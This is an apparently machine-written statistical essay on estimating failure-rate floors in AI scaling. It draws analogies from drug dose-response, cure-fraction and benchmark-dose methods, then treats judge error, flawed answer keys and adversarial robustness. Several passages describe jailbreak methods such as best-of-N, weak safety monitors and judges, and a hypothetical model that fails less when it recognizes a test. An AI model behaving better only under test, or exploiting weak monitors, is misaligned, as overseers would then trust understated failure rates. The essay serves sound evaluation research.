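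When d is much smaller than ED50, the drug's effect is approximately (Emax/ED50)·d. Doubling both Emax and ED50 leaves this expression unchanged, so we can estimate only their ratio from low doses. Suppose a company tests a painkiller at doses of up to 40 milligrams and measures relief on a scale of 0 to 100 points, and that E₀ is zero.

| Dose (mg) | Emax = 60, ED50 = 80 | Emax = 100, ED50 = 155 |
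|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| 400 | 50.0 | 72.1 |

With 100 patients per dose, a typical standard error would be about 2 points, over three times the largest gap between the curves at the tested doses. Yet one drug can relieve pain completely and the other cannot. Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen, in *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects*, note that estimates of both Emax and ED50 can be extremely imprecise unless the data show signs of reaching a maximum. They recommend estimating the initial slope, Emax/ED50, which the low doses do determine. In the example, the two slopes differ by only 16%, although one maximum is 67% higher than the other. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation under the Emax Model* (2024) examines samples that have no best estimate because no finite parameters maximize the likelihood.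 This can happen when the response rises in a straight line, because the fit keeps improving as Emax and ED50 both grow.

The scaling curve is closely related. Let failure fall from a guessing level y₀ as N rises, and replace d with N^b and ED50 with N₅₀^b:

y = y₀ − Emax·N^b/(N₅₀^b + N^b)

The floor, c, is y₀ − Emax. For models much larger than N₅₀, the size at which half the possible improvement has occurred, the curve approaches c + a·N^(-b), with a = Emax·N₅₀^b. A researcher who fits a floor is therefore estimating a maximum effect, usually without any models on the plateau.

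Laboratories that test drug candidates have practical rules for this situation. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support* describes tests of how strongly compounds bind to a receptor, in which binding should fall from 100% to 0% as the concentration rises. In one example, the tested concentrations did not reach the lower plateau, and the fitting program estimated it at 41.5% instead of 0%. Fixing the plateau at zero more than doubled the estimated half-maximal concentration and cut its relative error from 80% to 21%. In another example, a single faulty measurement raised the fitted plateau.

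The laboratory could correct the first mistake because it knew what the floor should be. For most failure rates nobody knows this, so fixing the floor, c, at zero would also be an assumption. A researcher can still check how much the other conclusions change under that assumption.

Sebaugh (2011), in *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation*, says to report a half-maximal concentration defined by the fitted plateaus only when at least two tested concentrations lie beyond each bend, where the curve turns toward its upper or lower plateau. The Assay Guidance Manual adds that the reported value should lie inside the tested range. If it does not, the laboratory should report only that it is greater than the highest tested concentration or less than the lowest.

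A power law approaches its floor so gradually that it has no definite bend. If we place the bend where four fifths of the excess over the floor at 1 billion parameters has disappeared, the example curve with a floor of 5% and an exponent of 0.27 bends at about 390 billion parameters. The five models in the example stop at 100 billion, so a researcher who followed Sebaugh's rule would need at least two much larger models before reporting a floor. Until then, the researcher would report an upper limit, such as "the floor is no higher than 11.8%", just as a dose-response study would report "greater than the highest concentration".

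### Cured patients and late relapses

Cancer researchers face the same problem with time on the horizontal axis. After treatment, the share of patients who have not relapsed falls, then levels off. Some of the remaining patients may be cured, while others will relapse later. In 1982 the statistician Vernon Farewell described a way to analyze such data by treating the patients as a mixture of these two groups. In its simplest form,

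S(t) = π + (1 − π)·S₀(t)

where S(t) is the share without a relapse at time t, π is the share cured, and S₀(t) is the share of uncured patients who have not yet relapsed. Like the floor c, the cure fraction π is a constant to which a declining term is added.

One hypothetical treatment cures 30% of patients, and the others relapse at a steady rate of 0.3 per year. A second cures nobody, but the relapse rate declines with time, so that the fraction of patients still relapse-free after t years is S(t) = exp(−0.21·t^0.83).

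| Years since treatment | 30% cured | Nobody cured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 24.2% |
| 20 | 30.2% | 8.0% |

In a trial with 500 patients and five years of follow-up, the standard error would be about 2 points in the later years, so the trial could not distinguish a treatment that cures almost a third of patients from one that cures none. Enrolling more patients would help somewhat, but following them longer would help much more. Farewell later warned against fitting these mixtures without independent evidence that a cured group exists.

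Statisticians have also developed tests of whether follow-up was long enough. Maller and Zhou proposed one in the 1990s that compares the gap between the last relapse and the end of follow-up with an equally long period ending with the last relapse. If N of n patients relapsed in that earlier period, the test computes (1 − N/n)^n, which is roughly e^(−N) when N is much smaller than n. This is about the chance of seeing no relapses in the gap if they were still happening at the earlier pace. If N is three or more, the chance is below 5%, and the test counts the follow-up as sufficient. A long period without relapses is evidence that they have become rarer, but it cannot rule out a small group who relapse much later.

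Applied to scaling, this idea calls for a failure rate that clearly falls over a wide range of model sizes and then stays flat over an equally wide range. The ranges should be measured as ratios, since each doubling in size matters about equally. A single model that fails about as often as the next smaller one provides very little evidence that the rate has leveled off.

It is also easier to approach the floor by following patients for longer than by building larger models. If uncured patients relapse at a steady rate of 0.3 per year, the share of patients who are uncured but have not yet relapsed shrinks tenfold in under eight years. If a model's failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.27, shrinking its excess over the floor tenfold requires a model about 5,000 times larger.

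### The benchmark dose

Regulators long relied on the no-observed-effect level, the highest tested dose at which the animals did not differ detectably from the control group. They divided it by a safety factor, often 100, to set an acceptable daily intake. Crump (1984) pointed out that this level depends on the design of the experiment as well as the substance. It has to be one of the tested doses. Smaller experiments also tend to give higher levels because they miss effects that larger ones would detect, so a company that tested fewer animals could get a higher limit.

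The same thing happens when researchers say that scaling stops helping at the point where neighboring models no longer differ significantly. On the example curve without a floor, the failure rate falls from 15.2% at 30 billion parameters to 11.9% at 100 billion. With 1,000 prompts per model, a researcher would detect this drop more often than not. With 200 prompts per model, the drop would be only about one standard error, and the researcher would usually conclude, wrongly, that the failure rate had stopped falling.

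Crump's remedy was the benchmark dose. Instead of asking where the effect vanishes, the researcher chooses a small effect that the experiment can measure and estimates the dose that causes it. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is an extra risk of 10%, where the extra risk is

(P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the share of animals that respond at dose d, and P(0) is the background rate. If 5% of the control group and 24% of a dosed group have tumors, the extra risk is 19/95, or 20%.

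The choice of curve makes little difference to the dose for a 10% risk, because that dose lies within or close to the tested range. It is 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 on the three curves from the National Academies' chapter. The highest estimate is about 11% above the lowest, whereas the doses for a one-in-a-million risk differed by a factor of about 950.

Regulators then use the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose, not the best estimate. A small or noisy experiment gives a wider interval and therefore a lower limit, so weak data no longer lead to a more permissive limit. To allow for uncertainty about the curve, the European Food Safety Authority's 2022 guidance recommends averaging over a set of curves with Bayesian methods. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2012 guidance instead compares the lower limits from all the curves that fit adequately. If those limits are within a factor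 of about three of each other, it recommends the curve with the lowest AIC; otherwise, it recommends considering the lowest limit.

Averaging works better here than it does for a floor, because the curves nearly agree about the quantity being averaged.

Even with a benchmark dose, regulators still have to get from a 10% risk to an acceptable one, and they do so through an open policy choice. For carcinogens that damage DNA, Idahosa-Taylor reports, European practice is to treat a human exposure as of low concern if it is at least 10,000 times smaller than the reference dose from animals. The data support the reference dose, and the margin allows for what they do not show about lower doses. If risk were proportional to dose, a dose 10,000 times smaller than one with a 10% risk would cause one case in 100,000 people. If the curve bends downward, the risk is lower.

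The equivalent for a scaling study is to choose a failure rate close to the measured ones and estimate the model size that reaches it. Of the two example curves, the one without a floor reaches 15% at 32 billion parameters, and the one with a 5% floor reaches it at 30 billion. They reach 6% at 3.1 trillion and 150 trillion parameters, respectively. A researcher could average the estimated size for 15% over several curves, report it with a confidence limit, and give the floor as a range. A developer who needs a rate far below the measured ones could then add an explicit safety margin instead of relying on whichever floor the fitting program returned.

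### Where scaling is harder than toxicology

Low-dose extrapolation has an advantage over extrapolation to larger AI models because both ends of the gap are measured. Crump and colleagues described it as interpolation, since the unknown doses lie between the lowest tested dose and a control group at zero. The dispute is about the shape of the curve between them. For a failure rate, the far end would be an infinitely large model, which nobody can test. The 44% limit on the error of a straight line therefore has no counterpart for failure rates, and researchers cannot subtract the background, because it is the floor they are trying to estimate.

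AI researchers can build a control group for the test by giving the judge responses known to be harmless and counting how many it marks as failures. This count shows whether judge error could account for a floor. But judge error is only one possible source of a floor, and the count does not show how many real failures would remain in a much larger model.

The other difference is that toxicologists assign animals to doses at random, so on average the groups differ only in dose. Nobody assigns model sizes this way, and developers often change their training methods between sizes. If the failure rate barely changes between two sizes, scale may have stopped helping, or it may have kept helping while a change in training made failures more common. The closest substitute for random assignment is to train every size on the same data with the same methods, as in the Pythia suite. This still leaves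 only a few models, whereas even a modest animal study has dozens of subjects at several doses.

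## Floors produced by the test itself

Many safety studies use another language model to judge whether each response is a failure, because people cannot read thousands of responses. If the judge flags 2% of harmless responses as failures, a model that never fails will still appear to fail 2% of the time. That 2% is a measurement floor, a nonzero reading that the test produces even when the true failure rate is zero.

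### How a judge's errors change the curve

Let p be the true failure rate. The judge's true-positive rate, t, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The measured failure rate q adds the two kinds of flags:

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f = f + (t − f)·p

As the true failure rate p falls to zero, the measured rate q falls to f, the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 30%·N^(-0.5), which has no floor, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of harmless responses.

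| N (billions) | True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 15.2% | 11% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 8.6% | 22% |
| 64 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 36% |
| 256 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 70% |

The measured rates follow 2% + 26.4%·N^(-0.5), which is exactly the floor curve, with the judge's false-positive rate as the floor. Better statistics can't reveal that the floor comes from the judge rather than the models, because the measured rate really does have a floor. With enough data, a profile likelihood interval for the floor would exclude zero, AICc would be lower for the curve with a floor, and that curve would correctly predict the next model's measured rate.

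The judge's missed failures matter most for the small models, which fail often. In this example the two kinds of error cancel at a true failure rate of about 17%. The judge undercounts failures above that rate and overcounts them below it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for accuracy scores. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate any accuracy below 75%.

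### Recovering the true rate

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

For the largest model in the table, this is (2.8 − 2)/0.88, or about 0.9%, which is right only because we know f and t exactly. A researcher has to estimate them from responses that people have labeled. If people labeled 200 responses as harmless, we would expect the judge to wrongly flag 4 of them, or 2%. But if it happened to flag 2, the corrected failure rate would be 2.1%, and if it flagged 6, −0.2%.

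Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

√[q(1−q)/n + (1−p)²·f(1−f)/m₀ + p²·t(1−t)/m₁] / (t − f)

where n is the number of prompts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labeled. With 1,000 prompts and 200 labeled responses of each kind, the standard error for the smallest model is 1.9 points on a rate of 30%, which is tolerable. For the largest model it is 1.3 points on a rate of 0.9%. Even unlimited prompts would only reduce that to 1.1 points, because most of the uncertainty is about f. Getting this part of the error down to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 labeled harmless responses.

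A worse judge makes the correction noisier still, because the variance grows in proportion to 1/(t − f)², according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The paper also warns against using one pair of error rates to compare several models, since the judge may be better at assessing some models than others. This is a serious problem for a scaling study. If the judge flags 3% of the largest model's harmless responses, but the researcher uses an average of 2% for every model, the corrected curve will still have a false floor of about 1.1%.

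When failures are rare, having people read every response the judge flags is often easier. For the largest model, they would read about 28 responses, of which 20 would be false alarms. Dividing the remaining 8 by the true-positive rate gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3 points, a quarter of the standard error from the correction. This works only if the readers are reliable, and it still requires an estimate of how many failures the judge missed.

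### How bad safety judges are

Automated judges usually agree well with people on the data that their developers use to validate them. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested whether this holds when someone is attacking the model. They tried 100 harmful requests on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods of getting a model to comply, from simply asking to automated searches for a prompt that works. People then rated responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful.

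They then gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so that guessing would be right half the time. On average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. When the attacker simply asked, one judge was right about 45% of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of responses from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

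These figures probably understate judges' accuracy on ordinary responses. Every response in the study had already triggered one judge, so the sample mostly lacked the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. For the same reason, we can't estimate f for a typical safety test from this study.

When an attack makes many attempts, the judge has many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. The best-of-N method sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, and researchers count a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently each time. If every response is harmless, the chance of at least one false flag in k attempts is 1 − 0.999^k, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and almost 100% for 10,000. The measurement floor can therefore be close to 100% even when the judge is rarely wrong about harmless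 responses. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-N had the highest success rate before they allowed for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

False positives can also matter in a simple test. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 plainly worded harmful requests to each of twelve models. Qwen2.5-72B, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all had a measured failure rate of 1.8%, although DeepSeek-V3 has over nine times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. Pal calculates that a false-positive rate of about 1.8% would account for all of these failures, so the apparent floor could come from the judge rather than the models. The type of judge that Pal used had a false-positive rate of about 12% on its developers' validation data, though Pal points out that it should rarely misjudge an easy refusal. If the false-positive rate was 1% and the true-positive rate was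 90%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.9%.

One person rechecked about 80 responses per model, which is too few to be conclusive. Even if the judge had flagged none of 80 harmless responses, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 3.7%.

### What zero failures can show

That last figure comes from a general rule. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent prompts without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

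(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails each prompt with probability p, its chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because for small p the logarithm of (1 − p)^n is about −n·p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with no failures in 1,000 prompts may therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, and to show that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 prompts without a failure. The rule also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the situations that matter, but a fixed list of test prompts seldom is.

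A perfect score therefore can't refute a low floor, such as 0.1%. It can also create a false one. Zero has no logarithm, so a researcher who fits logarithms of failure rates has to drop any model that never failed or replace its zero with a small number. Dropping the model discards the strongest evidence against a high floor. Counting half a failure instead gives every model with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts a rate of 0.05%, and the curve will level off there.

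### Wrong answer keys

Many tests need no judge because each question has a stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, the test marks a correct response as a failure. A benchmark in which 5% of the stored answers are wrong therefore has a measurement floor of about 5%, the same as if a judge had a false-positive rate of 5%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such errors in fifteen popular benchmarks where progress seemed to have stalled. They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or missing necessary information. One grade-school problem had ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers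 accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

But the other failures were real. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the leading models of January 2025 scored 100%. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. People had tended to assume the last 5% of errors on an old benchmark were all noise, so they had stopped looking for real failures there.

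Later audits have found the same problem in harder tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the best model's accuracy on a sample of *ImageNet-Hard*, a collection of difficult photographs, rose from 42.5% to 53.0% when the researchers also accepted corrected labels. Some of that gain may be undeserved, because accepting extra answers can only raise a score and two AI judges had proposed the corrections. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) provides firmer evidence, because human experts decided which labels to change. The task is to identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. On the 211 items whose label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5.

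The stored answer can also be a program, as in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software bugs and passes a model's repair if it satisfies a set of automated tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected a correct repair because it didn't use a function name the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so these flaws could account for most of the remaining 19.1% failure rate.

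A wrong answer key does not set a strict lower limit on the measured failure rate, though, because a model can match the key without being right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which named the parameter that the tests required. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), one model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests it had learned the benchmark's mistakes. A failure rate below the share of faulty questions may therefore be a sign that the test has leaked into the training data.

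### A fitted limit and a human check

The best-documented floor of this kind comes from image classification. Bartoldson and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. The attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range to make the network choose the wrong class. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training pictures in the same way and trains the network to classify the altered versions correctly.

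Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs. To fit their curves, they used networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and up to 100 million artificial pictures from seven generators of varying quality. For their main equation, they adapted the one Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models, so that the limit and the benefit of more data both depended on the quality of the pictures. They left the pictures from two generators out of the fit, and the curve predicted the results for those generators well, so the study is far better evidence than a fit to a few points.

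With perfect pictures, unlimited data and an unlimited network, the fitted loss was 0.48. They converted losses to accuracies with a straight line,

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·loss

which gives an accuracy under attack of about 90%, or a floor of 10% on the failure rate. Their best network, trained with the help of these curves, reached 73.71%, about three percentage points above the previous record.

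They then tested whether people could do better than the networks on the altered pictures. The best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified those 2,629, and the three people also classified the original versions. On average, the three people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals.

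Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack led the network and most of the people to choose the same wrong class. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one picture labeled "horse" after the attack. In the rest, no object was clear. If people would have correctly classified the 7,371 pictures they did not rate, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, almost the same as the fitted limit. Without the invalid pictures, people's accuracy would be 96.46% and the network's 79.49%.

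### What the agreement supports

The human check gives a reason for the failures to persist, which most claims about floors lack. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look convincingly like a dog and the test still counts "horse" as the only right answer, a better classifier need not score any higher. The 727 invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the test, so they could explain most of a 10% floor. This is good evidence that accuracy on this benchmark would stop rising somewhere below 100%, at least for networks that classify pictures roughly as people do.

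The evidence that the limit is 90% is much weaker. The best network failed on 26% of the pictures, so the fit had to extrapolate a long way. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network required. The line that converts loss to accuracy comes from networks with losses of about 0.7 or more, and nobody has checked it near 0.48.

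The fitted limit also depends on picture quality and on the choice of equation, so its agreement with the human figure to within a point is partly luck. The 90% limit assumes pictures of perfect quality, which nobody had. For one of the best generators available, the same equation and conversion give about 84%. A second equation, which also fitted well, gives about 87% for perfect pictures. The human figure matches the highest of these three limits, while GPT-4's equivalent score of 85.31% falls between the lower two.

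The human figure of 90.46% comes from three members of the research team, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 pictures they were assumed to get right. Any mistakes on those pictures would lower the figure. The rise to 96.46% is partly automatic, since the raters' mistakes largely determined which pictures to remove.

The altered pictures also came from attacks on one particular network. A more robust network would face different pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks were better at fooling people, so the share of invalid pictures might grow as networks improve. But a network might recover the original class from traces that people can't see. Proving that some error is unavoidable would require finding pictures from different classes that the attacker could turn into the same picture, because no classifier could then get both right.

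### Robustness research since then

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attacks of this kind, still lists the 73.71% network first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first. The lack of progress is consistent with the prediction that further gains would take a great deal of compute. It is almost no evidence for or against a limit at 90%, because no network has come close enough to test it.

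*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some further evidence of invalid pictures. It describes attacks on a different defense, using CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Successful attacks within the usual limit of 8/255 quite often also changed what people saw. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to one network or one set of pictures.

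Other work makes it harder to argue that robust networks see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained networks on larger photographs. They generated 1,008 pictures that made pairs of these networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On pictures made to have a given network disagree with another, the network's choice matched an individual person's 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other people matched the individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

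Reznik and colleagues searched specifically for disagreements, so these figures do not describe ordinary pictures. On the same 1,008 pictures, 17 other robust networks agreed with people 67% of the time. People and networks can have similar error rates without making the same errors, so the match at 90% does not show that invalid pictures cause the floor in the fitted curve.

Even if the 10% floor is exactly right, it is little help in judging how dangerous attacks on image classifiers are. Part of it comes from pictures that no longer look like their label, where the network's answer may be the sensible one. The failures that matter for safety are the 1,902 valid pictures, which people could still recognize and the network could not. They make up 19% of the test, and the fitted floor does not show how many a larger network would get right. Real attackers can also exceed the 8/255 limit,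 so the failure rate outside the test could be much higher than 10%.

### Tests that make the floor look too low

Errors in the other direction hide failures. MeanSparse, a modification of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 75.28% accuracy under RobustBench's standard attack, which would have been a new record. Under an attack adapted to the modification, it reached 73.10%, slightly less than the unmodified network. For another defense on the leaderboard, a stronger attack lowered accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. A curve fitted to results from a weak attack estimates how often that attack works on larger models, and a better attack may have a much higher floor.

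A judge that misses most failures has the same effect. If it flags no harmless responses but only 20% of real failures, a true floor of 5% will appear as 1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge with roughly this true-positive rate, which monitored AI agents that handled transactions for customers. In one batch of conversations, it flagged nothing. Rogan and Gladen's correction can't help in such a case, because zero flags are compatible with many failure rates. With a true-positive rate of 20%, no flags in 1,000 responses is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, five times the 0.3% limit that the rule for a perfect score usually gives.

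The most misleading case would be a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose every model in a family fails 10% of the time in ordinary use, but never fails on a prompt it recognizes as a test. If the smallest model recognizes none of the prompts and the next three recognize 50%, 75% and 87.5%, the measured failure rates will be 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. If each model is larger than the last by the same factor, these points form a straight line on logarithmic axes, falling towards zero. A held-out model might fall on the same line, even though the failure rate in ordinary use stayed at 10%.

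## Why failure curves flatten

A failure curve can level off even when the test has no errors. The cause is then in the models, their training or the task. Some of these plateaus end with more scale, others end only with a different change, and a few are permanent.

### When another resource stays fixed

Researchers often enlarge the models while holding something else constant. In the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models,

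L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

only the second term contains the model size N. If the number of training tokens D stays the same, the loss L therefore approaches the conditional floor E + B/D^β as N grows.

The exponent β determines how much the limit falls as training data grows. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) cites a corrected β of 0.366 from the reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues. At that value, doubling the data removes 22% of the data term, and ten times as much data removes 57%. On the refitted curve with E = 1.82, the limit is 1.95 for 300 billion tokens, so training on 3 trillion would lower it to about 1.88.

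A failure rate can behave in the same way. In this invented example, N is in billions of parameters and D is the amount of data as a multiple of the smallest model's training set:

y = 24%·N^(-0.5) + 6%·D^(-0.5)

| N (billions) | D = 1 throughout | D = 4 throughout | D grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| 16 | 12% | 9% | 7.5% |
| 64 | 9% | 6% | 3.8% |
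| 256 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Limit | 6% | 3% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the first series could not tell that its floor depends on the amount of training data. Retraining the models on four times as much data would reveal the dependence, because the floor would halve. Großmann and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they varied the training data for their materials models.

A carefully designed experiment can create such a floor. The Pythia models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so as model size increases, their loss levels off at the limit for that amount of data.

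Majumdar derives a different equation, in which the loss depends only on the scarcer resource:

L = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H(Y|X)

The last term is the entropy of the output Y given the input X, and it corresponds to E. With D fixed, the loss falls until the two terms inside the brackets are equal, then abruptly stops at the same limit as before. In the invented example, the first series would become 24%, 12%, 6%, 6% and 6%, so the largest models would already be at the floor and nobody would have to extrapolate. Majumdar derives this equation from assumptions about the statistical structure of tasks, and the paper's numerical illustrations do not test it on training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their sum to over 400 runs. The two equations differ less than they seem, because the sum of two positive terms is never more than twice the larger one.

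A model's architecture can also impose a limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it has to give each ending the same probability in both sentences. Making the right ending for one sentence more likely also makes the wrong ending for the other more likely, so the model's error rate over the pair is at least 50%. More training text or more parameters cannot change this, but a longer context does.

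More often, a new architecture changes how quickly a model learns. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a language model of 7 billion parameters with recurrent layers, which process text in sequence. The new model reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, so each token was worth about 1.5 tokens in the original model. If the whole saving came from the data term, then with a β of 0.366 that term would be about 15% smaller for the same data. After the first stage of training, however, the new model was better at mathematics but slightly worse at code and general question answering.

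### Several kinds of failure

A curve can flatten without any floor if the test includes several kinds of failure and some shrink faster than others. With two kinds, the total might be

y = 20%·N^(-0.5) + 5%·N^(-0.05)

| N (billions) | Fast-shrinking kind | Slow-shrinking kind | Total | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 0.20 |
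| 1,000 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 0.08 |

Both terms tend to zero, so the total does too, even though it seems to be settling at about 3%. It would not fall to 1% until models had about 10^23 parameters.

The last column shows why the curve flattens. For a sum of power laws, the steepness (the percentage fall in failures when scale grows by 1%) is the average of the exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the remaining failures. At 1 billion parameters, the fast-shrinking kind makes up 80% of failures, so the steepness is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.41. At 1 trillion, it makes up only 15%, and the steepness drops to about 0.12, closer to the slow-shrinking kind's 0.05.

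Canale proves a general version for the growing cost of correcting failures. If a total is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, its local exponent changes with the logarithm of N at a rate equal to the variance of the individual exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. A variance cannot be negative, so the local exponent can only rise towards the largest one. The proof also allows negative exponents, so it covers declining failure rates. In that case, the largest exponent is the one nearest zero, which belongs to the kind of failure that shrinks most slowly. With two kinds of failure, the curve bends most sharply where they are equally common, because the variance is greatest there. In the example, this happens at about 22 billion parameters, which is within the range that many researchers test.

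A true floor is the special case where the slowest kind of failure has an exponent of exactly zero, since c·N^0 is just c. Measurements can establish a floor only if they distinguish an exponent of 0 from one of, say, 0.05. The next table shows how hard that is by comparing the predictions of two curves fitted to the exact failure rates at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.

| N (billions) | True rate | Power law without a floor | Curve with a fitted floor of 3.5% |
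|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Canale's result guarantees that the power law in the third column predicts too few failures at every larger size. The floor curve predicts too many here, but at 1 trillion parameters it is within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. Even if a researcher knew the smaller models' failure rates exactly, they would need more than 50,000 prompts at that size to detect the difference.

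With accurate enough data, changes in the fitted floor reveal the mixture. The floor is 3.1% when fitted to the rates at 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, but 2.7% when fitted to those at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 billion. A true floor would stay the same, so if the fitted floor keeps dropping as larger models are added, the plateau is probably a slow decline.

Even a steepness close to zero would not prove that a floor exists. If there are many kinds of failure, with exponents spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is proportional to (1 − 1/N)/ln N. Both the failure rate and its steepness then tend to zero as N grows.

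Mixtures do not explain every plateau. A sum of declining power laws can only become less steep, so a mixture cannot explain a proportional decline that speeds up, such as the one Yao and colleagues reported in reward-hacking rates between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Canale also notes that the prediction can fail if a kind of failure saturates or vanishes at some scale.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found in *Refusing the Impossible* that different kinds of failure respond very differently to scale. They wrote 270 programming requests to test whether a model would invent something, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the exact number of different items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software packages or features that do not exist. The right response was to point out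 the problem, and a model failed if it wrote code as though the request made sense.

| Request | Failure rate, models up to 7 billion parameters | Failure rate, models of at least 80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% |
| Nonexistent package or feature | 88% | 61% |

If both rates followed power laws, the exponent for impossible tasks would be about 2.6 times the exponent for nonexistent packages or features. The mix of tasks that test designers choose therefore affects how flat the overall curve looks. On a test with 90% impossible tasks and 10% nonexistent packages or features, the failure rate would fall from 84% to 35%. With the proportions reversed, the same models' failure rate would fall from 88% to 58%.

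Two groups of models are too few to show that either rate follows a power law, and the models also differed in their training. Two models from the same family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, had the same overall failure rate. But there is strong evidence that the kind of request matters. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but they wrote code for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones.

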